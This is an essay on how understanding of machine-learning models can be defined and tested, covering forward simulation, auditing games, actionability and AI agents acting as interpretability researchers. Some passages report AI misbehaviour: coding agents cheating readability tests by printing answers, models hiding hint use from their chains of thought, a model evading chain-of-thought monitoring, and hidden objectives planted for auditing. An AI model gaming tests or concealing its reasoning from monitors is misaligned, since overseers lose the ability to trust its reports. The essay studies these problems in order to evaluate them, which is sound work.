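Practitioners who saw the false spike at 38 were confident that they understood the charts, but most missed the error. Finding out what they had understood requires a test, and choosing a test requires some view of what understanding is. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that explanations across the whole field have no well-defined goal unless researchers first know what it means to understand a model.

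### Answering "what if" questions

According to Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the explanation's information about causal patterns. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one thing changes when someone changes another and keeps everything else the same. The sign of understanding is therefore an ability, and *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding by what people can do.

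Ana knows from the lender's refusal letter that an income of 40 would have been enough. She can work out what would happen if she earned 45, but not what would happen if she moved to postcode A. She still understands her refusal to some extent. Fleisher notes that philosophers generally agree that understanding comes in degrees and is more than an "aha!" feeling.

Some researchers define interpretability without testing anybody. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to a user with limited time and a fixed vocabulary. The model must use each concept as the user does, the concepts must fully determine the output, and the model must combine them in ways simple enough for the user to follow. A rule with a thousand clauses would fail the third condition. Once researchers have recorded how the user applies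 each concept, they can check much of this by calculation. But the conditions assume an idealised user, and a real practitioner may still misread a model that meets all three.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

A "what if" question can be about the model or about the world, and the answers may differ. Changing a pneumonia patient's asthma entry from yes to no would raise the model's predicted risk but would not make the patient sicker. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* is mostly concerned with the world. She argues that when a neural network fails to help scientists understand something, the main obstacle is link uncertainty (a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it represents) rather than the network's opacity.

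Her first example is a model that Thomas Schelling designed to study racial segregation, which anyone can run with coins on a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three of them match it, yet the board ends up segregated. Everything about this model is visible, but at first it showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation. Following every move of a particular coin would not have shown whether they had done so in real cities. To find that out, researchers had to study how people choose where to live, and even then the evidence was limited.

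Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network's link to the disease is strong. The second, called Deep Patient, predicts a range of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes its link to the causes of disease weaker.

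The third network predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person, it distinguished gay from straight men 91% of the time and lesbians from straight women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that, regardless of its accuracy, the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

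The three cases are good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't. All three networks are equally opaque, so comparing them can't show what effect opacity has. Opacity and uncertainty about the link are also hard to separate. Whether deep patient relies on doctors' decisions to order tests is a question about both the network and medicine, and someone who could see what the network relied on would be less uncertain about the link.

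Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, which is what many practitioners want to know. Her argument is most useful to them as a warning about tests, because a developer could answer every question about the pneumonia model correctly and still wrongly believe that asthma protects people.

### Explanations that are false on purpose

Many explanation methods describe a complicated model by building a simpler one. The linear models that LIME fits, for example, work differently from the network they describe and sometimes give different answers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using readable models instead of complicated ones. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding".

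Fleisher replies that science uses many models that are deliberately false and still help people understand the world. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and the amount of gas. It assumes that the molecules never interact, although they do. A more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simple one still learn something true about how gases behave. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use an even less realistic model, which assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction.

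Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher argues that idealisations, including LIME's, make a model simple enough to follow, mark what makes no important difference, and focus attention on one causal pattern among many. When LIME greys out most of a photograph, it treats the grey parts as having no influence. This is rarely exactly true, but it lets the reader ignore them. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

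This is a good answer to the claim that an inexact explanation can't give anyone real understanding. But people who use the gas law know roughly when it stops working, and readers of a LIME explanation often don't know when it does. Suppose a model's predicted risk of default, in percent, is the square of an applicant's debt in thousands. An applicant who owes 3 thousand has a predicted risk of 9%. A straight line fitted to the model's predictions very near that point rises by six percentage points for each extra thousand of debt.

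| Debt (thousands) | Risk according to the line | Risk according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 15% | 16% |
| 8 | 39% | 64% |

The line is a good idealisation for this applicant but a bad one for somebody who owes 8. A person who understands the model knows both facts, so a test should include cases where the simple explanation fails. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) discusses the related problem of separating idealisations from explanations that deceive.

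### Does anyone need to understand the model?

The philosopher Krishnan doubts that interpretability is necessary for the purposes people want it to serve. The lender's two thresholds show how this could be true. A regulator who wants to know whether the lender treats postcodes differently can compare approval rates across postcodes for people with the same income. The regulator doesn't need to know how the model produces the difference, and an explanation might even distract from it.

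The doubt is weaker when nobody has thought of the right comparison. The pneumonia team could have compared death rates for patients with and without asthma at any time, but the idea came from reading a rule in the model. The explanation helped by raising a question, although other sources, such as a conversation with a doctor, might have worked as well.

Krishnan's argument reasonably implies that people who build explanation tools must state the goal of an explanation and show that people reach it better with the explanation than with a simple check. The available tests differ mainly in which goal they measure.

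### Asking people whether they understand

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand the model. Hoffman and colleagues developed self-report scales on which people rate an explanation and their own grasp of it. A questionnaire is inexpensive, works for any kind of model and allows comparisons between studies.

Its weakness is that people are often overconfident. Kaur and colleagues' two larger studies gave conflicting results even on whether more confident people tend to be more accurate.

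Self-report is better evidence of whether people will use an explanation than of whether they understand the model. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as a separate requirement from faithfulness, because an accurate explanation that nobody can follow is unlikely to change any decision. A developer choosing between two dashboards has good reason to ask which one her colleagues find clearer, but she shouldn't treat their answers as a measure of what they have learned.

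Confidence ratings are more informative when people rate something specific, such as how likely the model is to approve a particular applicant, because their ratings can then be compared with a correct answer. There is no such answer when people rate how well they understand the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

A second test is forward simulation, in which a person studies a model, perhaps with an explanation, and then predicts its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal have used this test to evaluate explanations, as have Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In a common "what if" variation, the person sees an input and its output, and predicts how the output would change if one detail of the input were different.

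Marking the test is easy, because the correct answer is whatever the model does, but choosing the questions is much harder. Suppose Ana is tested on six applicants, with incomes of 20, 30 and 50 in each postcode. She believes that everybody needs an income of 40. She will be wrong about the applicant in postcode A who earns 30 and right about the other five, for a score of 83%. If every applicant in the test earns 30, the same belief scores 50%, no better than guessing. A random sample of cases can easily miss a false belief, because most cases are ones that any sensible theory gets right.

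People can also predict a model's outputs well by solving the problem themselves. Model A, which wrote captions for photographs, correctly described 92% of the people in the company's kitchen pictures. Someone who knew nothing about the model could predict its captions with 92% accuracy just by looking at who was in the picture. Forward simulation therefore tests understanding best on cases where the model is wrong or where two theories about it predict different outputs.

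The photographs that the data scientist used to test her apron hypothesis have this property. They showed 50 men wearing aprons in workshops and shops, of whom Model A called 36 women, and 50 men in kitchens without aprons, of whom it called six women. Suppose four people who haven't seen these results estimate the chance that each caption will say "woman". One standard way to mark such estimates is the Brier score,

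$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the person's estimate for photograph $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the caption says "woman" and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| What the person believes | Estimate for men with aprons elsewhere | Estimate for men in kitchens without aprons | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is always right | 0% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Kitchens cause the errors | 4% | 38% | 0.42 |
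| Aprons cause the errors | 75% | 13% | 0.15 |
| No idea | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The estimates in the second and third rows come from the data scientist's earlier photographs. The belief about kitchens passed a fair test on 400 photographs, but here it does no better than assuming that the model is always right, and worse than having no idea. The belief would still have scored well in a test on more photographs like those 400.

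In a fair test, people see explanations while they are learning about the model but not while they are answering questions. The SHAP scores for a case and the baseline add up to the model's output, so anyone who sees the scores during the test can calculate the answer. A fair test also needs a comparison group that sees the same inputs and outputs without explanations, because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone.

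Short tests are imprecise. If someone predicts 16 of 20 outputs correctly, the usual 95% margin of error on that 80% is about 18 percentage points. Twenty questions may be enough to compare two large groups, but they give little evidence of whether a particular auditor understands the model well enough to approve it.

### Finding a planted fault

In a third kind of test, researchers build a fault into a model and see whether people can find it. Kaur and colleagues used the altered ages, and Adebayo and colleagues used shortcuts such as blurred backgrounds. The method suits practitioners because finding faults is a large part of their work. Researchers also know in advance what the fault is, which they almost never do with a real model.

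In 2025 Marks and colleagues turned the idea into an auditing game for language models, in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Successors such as AuditBench followed in 2026. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, also lists finding the hidden goal of a "model organism" as a task researchers could use to test their methods. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a certain problem so that others can study it.

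The result of an auditing game depends on the team, its tools and its access to the model, so to learn whether a tool helps, the organisers have to give it to some teams and not others. Orgad and colleagues object that researchers mostly compare interpretability methods with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and want comparisons with ordinary methods as well. By that standard, a team that studies the model's activations should beat an equally skilled team that only talks to the model. If it doesn't, the activations may still be interesting, but studying them hasn't helped anyone find the fault.

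The games also need models without a fault. Suppose a team detects 80% of hidden objectives but also reports a hidden objective in 20% of the models that have none. If 50 of 1,000 real models have a hidden objective, the results would be as follows.

| | Team reports a hidden objective | Team reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 models with one | 40 | 10 |
| 950 models without one | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 reports, or 17%, would be correct. Testers could never discover this from a game in which every model has a fault. False reports are a realistic risk, since Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that didn't use it.

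Players usually know that there is something to find. This may be the largest difference from ordinary work, where a practitioner looking at a normal-seeming age curve has no such hint. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, because whoever planted it had to describe it first, and the description can be as short as "the model secretly prefers one supplier." A network may have learned some mixture of habits that no short sentence captures, and a team that is very good at finding planted faults may be poor at finding such a mixture.

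A team can also find the fault without fully understanding it. For example, it might discover the model's preference for one supplier from a single answer that happened to reveal it. The organisers could then ask a question that is harder to answer by luck, such as which new requests will trigger the preference. This adds forward simulation to the game, on the cases where the model's behaviour is unusual.

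### Learning something from the model

The most ambitious test applies to models that are better than people at some task. A person who understands what such a model has learned should get better at the task too. Schut and colleagues tried this in 2025 with AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. They used concept vectors to extract chess ideas that were new to human players, and grandmasters studied them. Orgad and colleagues count the study among the successes of interpretability research because it found concepts that people could learn.

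This test is hard to pass by accident, because finding a chart plausible doesn't make anyone better at chess, and grandmasters already know most of what books can teach them. It also checks the explanation and the reader together, so an idea that is faithful to the program but too complicated for people to use would fail.

A test of this kind needs a comparison group. Strong players who spend hours on unusual positions may improve because of the practice, or because they have seen many excellent moves, regardless of the concepts. The comparison group should study AlphaZero's moves in positions that have no concept in common, which would isolate the effect of the concepts. Both groups should then solve new positions, because a player who has only memorised the examples will not know what to do in a different one. Grandmasters are scarce, so experiments like this will usually be small.

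A failure is difficult to interpret because the researchers may have extracted the wrong idea, the player may not have understood it, or the program's skill may depend on calculating more positions than any person can. The test is therefore much better at confirming understanding than at ruling it out.

Chess is also an unusually convenient subject. Its rules are complete, and people can check whether a move was good by playing on, so it has very little of what Sullivan calls link uncertainty. In medicine, a doctor could learn a model's idea perfectly and still be misled about patients, as with the asthma pattern.

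### Judging an insight by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers judge interpretability by what it allows people to do. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions towards a goal outside interpretability. These must be decisions that people would not otherwise have made, such as removing bad training data, changing a model or refusing to rely on it.

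Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely someone has described the action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. The data scientist's discovery about aprons could be at several points along these dimensions.

| What she reports | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "Our results could help make captions fairer" | Low | Low |
| "Add 500 photographs of men in aprons to the training data" | High | Low |
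| "We added them, errors on new photographs fell from 36 in 50 to 5, and other captions did not get worse" | High | High |

The numbers in the last row are invented, but Orgad and colleagues cite real work with both qualities. Robotics researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour, to find harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. After removing those demonstrations, they got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

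For actions that change a model, Orgad and colleagues ask whether the method beats simpler ones such as rewriting the prompt, whether the finding holds in other models and settings, and whether the change leaves unrelated behaviour alone. For explanations meant to help people use a model, they ask whether people do the task better with the explanations. They note that testing this usually requires experiments with people, and that earlier research gives little reason to assume the explanations will help.

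The proposal answers Krishnan's doubt because it requires researchers to show that interpretability achieves something easier methods don't. It also responds to a problem of incentives. Orgad and colleagues write that a paper can be accepted for the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They cite a study which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for ideas, and rarely for changes to how people train, design or evaluate models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* had already complained in 2018 that the field was drifting away from real problems.

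Actionability can mislead as a test of understanding, because an action can fail even when the insight behind it is right, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the insight. If the data scientist had wrongly believed that kitchens were the problem and added thousands of varied photographs of men, some of the men would have been wearing aprons. The captions would have improved, and her false belief would have seemed correct. Comparing her fix with adding the same number of randomly chosen photographs would help to catch this.

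Someone can also understand a model better without doing anything differently. Suppose an auditor confirms that a lender's new model treats all postcodes alike, and the release goes ahead as it would have anyway. Her work counts for little under the strict definition. Orgad and colleagues could answer that they include better-calibrated trust among the benefits of interpretability, and the lender does now have better grounds for trusting its model. But if a change in trust is enough, the standard becomes much easier to meet, and somebody has to check whether the trust is deserved, which requires a test such as forward simulation.

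### Pragmatists and the case for curiosity

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related argument a few months earlier. Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence go well, and a proxy task that gives evidence of progress towards it. Examples of proxy tasks include finding a model organism's hidden goal and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an undesired behaviour. The second task is close to forward simulation but has a practical purpose.

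In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives two reasons for wanting such tasks. Researchers fool themselves easily, so they need an objective check that an insight is true. A true insight may still be useless, so the check should relate to something that matters. The two proposals differ mostly in scope. Nanda and colleagues care about the safety of very advanced AI, while Orgad and colleagues argue for a broader standard that also counts better performance and benefits to ordinary users.

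The opposing case starts from how hard it is to predict which research will be useful. *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau's (2025) reply to Nanda at a research workshop, tells the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise his position as a defence of curiosity-driven research, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, and suspects that asking scientists to justify their work by its likely impact steers them away from important discoveries.

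Orgad and colleagues' own examples give this argument some support, because the original papers offered no validated action but still influenced later practical work. Early work on language models described certain layers as a kind of memory that matches patterns to stored information. This later helped researchers develop ways to edit facts inside a model. Other researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a network that help it pick up patterns in its input text, and their discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a model with a different architecture.

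All of this defends curiosity by its eventual usefulness, but there is also a good case that understanding is worth having for its own sake. People value knowing how stars form or how bats came to share food without expecting to act on that knowledge. Language models are among the strangest things people have built, and wanting to know how they work needs no more justification than wanting to know how a cell works. This attitude also has a practical benefit, because a researcher who looks only for what a task rewards will tend to miss whatever the task's designer didn't think of, and those may be the most important facts about a model.

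The examples from history show that undirected research can lead to great discoveries, but not that it is the best use of the next year's funding. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and nobody keeps a list of the equally curious people whose work did not.

The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues write that they do not disagree with Bau, and call exploratory work imperative for the field even when it produces no recommendations for action. They want researchers to keep track of what insights make possible, but they don't require every paper to be useful immediately. Nanda and colleagues accept projects that start from curiosity, as long as researchers eventually validate the results on a proxy task.

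That last condition need not limit curiosity-driven research much. The rhyming study had no obvious application, but the researchers could check a prediction based on its claim that the model was planning ahead. Even an exploratory finding with no use yet should help someone predict what the model will do next.

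## When a language model does part of the work

The data scientist who studied the captioning model read captions, gathered photographs and counted errors herself. A language model could now do much of this for her. It could write tests for the model she is studying, or examine that model and explain it to her. If she is studying a language model, she could also ask it to explain its own answers. All of this saves work, but she may still be unable to predict what the model she is studying will do next.

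### Writing the tests

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* describes AdaTest++, an early tool of this kind that Rastogi and her co-authors built in 2023. It extends AdaTest, in which a language model reads a person's tests of another model and writes similar ones. The person throws out bad suggestions and marks whether the audited model passed the rest. AdaTest users couldn't see what the language model counted as similar and had little control over what it wrote next.

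AdaTest++ added a box where people could describe in ordinary English the tests they wanted, such as sentences about friendship. It also showed the topics they had covered as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests on each branch. If neither "Pass" nor "Fail" seemed right, they could choose "Not Sure", which put the result in a separate folder. This option matters because some odd results show only that nobody has decided what the model should do. For example, auditors were unsure whether a sentence about a single mother working to support her children is positive.

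To improve the tool, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers audit a model that labels text as positive or negative. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They used what they already knew, for example that these models handle negation badly, and they generalized from failures. When the model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would mislabel any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. The team turned these strategies into fill-in prompts for less experienced auditors.

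Six practitioners at a technology company then used the tool for 30 minutes each. Three audited Microsoft's commercial sentiment model and found about 28 failures each. The other three audited a question-answering bot built on GPT-3 and found about 20 each. Together the failures covered 26 topics. The language model wrote the tests that exposed 80% of the failures in the sentiment model and 64% of those in the bot.

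People did most of the interpreting. They chose what to explore, sorted failures into groups such as "model cannot do math", and proposed what the failures had in common. The study did not examine assessment, the last of the four stages, so it can't show whether people's beliefs about the models were true.

Some of those beliefs are open to doubt. One auditor asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons without collecting unbiased sentences about Mormons for comparison. Two others, looking for arithmetic mistakes, didn't save the questions the bot got right. A tool that writes examples on request can make this habit worse, because it supplies whatever evidence the person asked for. In the GPT-3 task, the same language model wrote the questions and answered them, so a gap in its knowledge could have affected both.

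GPT-3 is several generations old and the study had no comparison group, so its failure counts are weak evidence about current tools. Its division of labour is still worth comparing with newer ones, such as the one Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) propose in *How Much Can AI Understand?* for helping Wikipedia editors follow long discussions. Their system extracts and ranks information, connects related pieces and presents the result, while people develop and communicate the interpretation. Cho and colleagues argue that when the system does more of the interpretation, its users do less and rely more on its judgement. A very selective summary can make a group appear to agree when it doesn't.

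An auditor faces the same trade-off. If a language model sorts 300 failures into five groups, she saves an afternoon but may never see the few failures that fit none of the groups. Residue of this kind led the Xerox team to better templates. Cho and colleagues recommend linking the system's output to the original data, which would at least let her look for the failures that don't fit.

### A model that teaches

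*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should do more of the explaining. (Kim also led the work on TCAV.) In agentic interpretability, a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over a multi-turn conversation. It forms a mental model of the person, including what she knows and what confuses her, and uses this to help her improve her own mental model of the language model.

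The paper contains hypothetical examples and no experiment. In one example, a chess program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and designs puzzles to suit that player. In another, researchers question a language model while switching off parts of its network, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery.

Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake, but they still want to measure it, for example by forward simulation. In that test, someone who has learned in conversation that a model rates flowery language highly should be able to predict how it will rate new answers.

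The researchers also acknowledge several difficulties. Each conversation depends on the person, so experiments are hard to repeat. A conversation produces no fixed explanation for others to inspect, although the model could write a report at the end. Models often can't identify the causes of their own behavior. A deceptive model could mislead the person, so for high-stakes safety work the researchers think that examining a model's internals directly may be better.

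A model with detailed information about its listener can also predict which explanation she will accept most readily. If developers train it on users' ratings, it may learn to give that explanation whether or not it is faithful, and practitioners already accept plausible explanations too easily. Training it on how well its listeners predict new cases would be safer, because the model would have to correct their mistakes.

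### Models for agents to read

Language models that run programs and choose their own next steps, usually called agents, do a growing share of data analysis. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that these agents need statistical models designed for them to read, because existing tools often produce charts meant for people.

In one study, coding agents tried to invent models that predict well on 65 datasets and are also easy to read. Each agent edited a short program, measured the result, recorded it and tried again, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. A second language model tested readability by forward simulation. It received only the text that the fitted model printed about itself, such as an equation, and answered questions about it, for example what the fitted model would predict for a certain input, or which input would give a prediction of 8.5.

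Nine runs produced 467 models. TabPFN, a very accurate existing method, passed 17% of the reading tests. An ordinary linear equation passed 69% but predicted much less accurately. One of the new models, HingeEBM, passed 71% and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN.

Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents. A language model scored the agents' work on 13 datasets by comparing it with analyses by human experts. Scores rose by 8% for the strongest agent and by up to 73% for the others. Pointing agents to existing packages of readable models made little difference. On mortgage data, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and one agent's score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10.

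Some of the coding agents cheated by having their models print the answers to the 43 reading tests used during development. The researchers discovered this with another 157 tests that the agents had not seen.

HingeEBM is harder to judge because it prints a single slope for an input but predicts with a bent line, so the slope is a simplification, like LIME's straight lines. Suppose predicted pay rises by 2 thousand a year for the first five years in a job and then stays flat for the next five. For workers spread evenly over the ten years, the best single slope is 1 thousand a year, which doesn't match the predicted yearly rise for any of them.

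Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the new models. Many people could probably follow a short printed equation. But the coding agents kept whatever helped a language model answer questions, and a person might have learned more from a plotted curve.

### Grading the automated researchers

Other agents study the inside of a neural network. In a language model, a circuit is a group of parts that together perform one task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what each part of a circuit does. At each step, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It used its analysis tools about 14 times per part.

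The researchers compared the system's conclusions with human experts' published explanations of six circuits. The system did fairly well, but only about as well as a simpler one in which the same language model received one fixed batch of results and explained them immediately.

Agreement with experts was an unreliable measure, partly because the experts' own explanations were sometimes doubtful. One publication described part of a circuit as attending to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). In 150 new examples, that part attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

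Claude had also memorised at least one of the published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the parts and what they do. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task. To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed more and more noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy barely changed until the results were mostly noise, and then fell sharply. So the agent did use the evidence, although memory may have helped it cope with moderate noise.

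They propose another check that needs no expert. If two parts do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the network's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable parts together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07 across circuits. The check can help choose between groupings, but it does not test the descriptions, so an agent could group the parts perfectly and still be wrong about what every group does.

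An agent's write-up can also contradict the agent's own results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes evaluators that run an agent's code and read its conclusions. In one example, the agent wrote that a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit performed worse than a random one. Someone who read only the write-up would have wrongly believed that the circuit supported the hypothesis.

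### Asking a model to explain itself

Someone studying a language model can ask it why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. Researchers often test whether this text is faithful by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model chooses C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models and found that the models often used hints without mentioning them.

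Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models chose the answer that a misleading hint suggested. Someone reading only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence more than half the time. Reading the chain of thought as well helped a lot, but in 11.8% of cases neither the chain of thought nor the final answer mentioned the hint. Such figures depend on how researchers classify the texts. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of cases as faithful and another rated 82.6% as faithful.

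An explanation that omits a hint may still contain useful information about the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help someone predict what a model will do. In their experiment, a language model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other language models then predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

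$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they provide 9 of the 30 points that were available, for a score of 30%.

The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about their behaviour. Even with the best explanations, the predictors made nearly two-thirds as many mistakes as they did without them.

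Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men. The stated principle sounded reasonable, and only the second case showed that the model wasn't following it.

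The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and two language models. The people guessed how a "robot" would answer follow-up questions. Hong and Roth report that explanations made people more accurate too, but the participants saw explanations only in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The weaker language model gained about 30 percentage points from explanations and the stronger one about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped the models slightly more than chains of thought did.

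### Does a model know itself best?

Asking a model about itself would be especially valuable if it had information that nobody else could get by watching it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the name "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that models have such information. Mayne and colleagues' results support the hypothesis, because models' own explanations were more helpful than those from other models that had given the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

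*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly found that models trained to describe their own internal features did so more accurately than other models trained to describe those same features. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model must first learn to translate it.

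A stricter test is to train two models on the same examples of how one of them behaves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the outside model predicted the behaviour as well as the model predicting itself. The experiment used two small models, so it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. Training also substantially improved models' predictions of their own behaviour. If an outside model can learn to predict just as well, a practitioner has an independent source to compare with the model's own account, which may matter more to her than the dispute about privileged access.

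A model's chain of thought may also become less informative in later versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that it is harder to detect what Astra is doing by reading its chain of thought than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra's everyday explanations are false. But a practitioner who found an older model's explanations reliable would still need to test the new model's. OpenAI also concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

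### If the agent understands the model, do we?

Even if agents improve until their reports are almost always correct, the people who read those reports may not understand a model that the agent understands.

We can test this claim with the captioning model. An agent runs Model A on thousands of photographs overnight. In a short report, it correctly tells the product manager that Model A describes 72% of men in aprons as women, compared with 12% of men in kitchens without aprons. A hospital then asks to use the captions, and the manager has to predict what Model A will do with photographs of its staff. The results in this table are invented.

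| What if the man is wearing... | Manager's prediction, from the report | Agent's prediction, from its experiments | Model A's caption says "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catering apron? | Usually wrong | Usually wrong | 35 of 50 |
| A surgical gown? | Doesn't know | Usually wrong | 33 of 50 |
| A white lab coat? | Doesn't know | Usually right | 3 of 50 |

The agent had edited photographs and found that Model A responds to ties at the neck and waist, which gowns have and lab coats don't. The manager knows a true fact about aprons but can't tell which other garments it applies to. The agent understands this part of Model A's behaviour better than the manager does, since forward simulation counts the agent as understanding it and the manager as not.

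If the report had mentioned the ties, the manager could have answered all three questions. But her next question might be about something else the agent left out, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the experiments she wanted to avoid reading. The agent could have chosen better what to include if it had known about the hospital. This is a good argument for the kind of conversation Kim and colleagues propose. If the agent had asked the manager to predict a few captions, both would quickly have learned what she didn't know.

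An obvious reply is that people depend on their colleagues' understanding all the time. The pneumonia researchers found out why asthmatics survived by asking the doctors on their team. The manager could likewise ask the agent about gowns and get the right answer, so perhaps it doesn't matter that she couldn't have worked it out herself.

This is a good reply when someone knows what to ask. The pneumonia researchers could ask a useful question because they had read the asthma rule. If the manager assumes that only aprons cause trouble, she has no reason to ask about gowns, and the hospital will discover the problem after it starts using the captions.

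Trust in a colleague also depends on evidence that may be missing for an agent. The manager has probably seen her engineers be right and wrong over several years. An agent has a comparable record only if somebody has tested it on models with known faults, as in auditing games, and it may have succeeded there partly from memory. She can ask a second engineer for an independent opinion, but a second agent built on the same language model may repeat the first one's mistake.

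People are not always better. In the earlier example, an engineer learned about the aprons while the manager kept acting on the old theory about kitchens. Relying on an agent can be reasonable if it has a good record on similar models and the manager can question it when something new comes up. Before she agrees to supply the hospital, she could write down her own predictions for twenty photographs of its staff and have the agent run Model A on them. If she gets many wrong, she should question the agent further.
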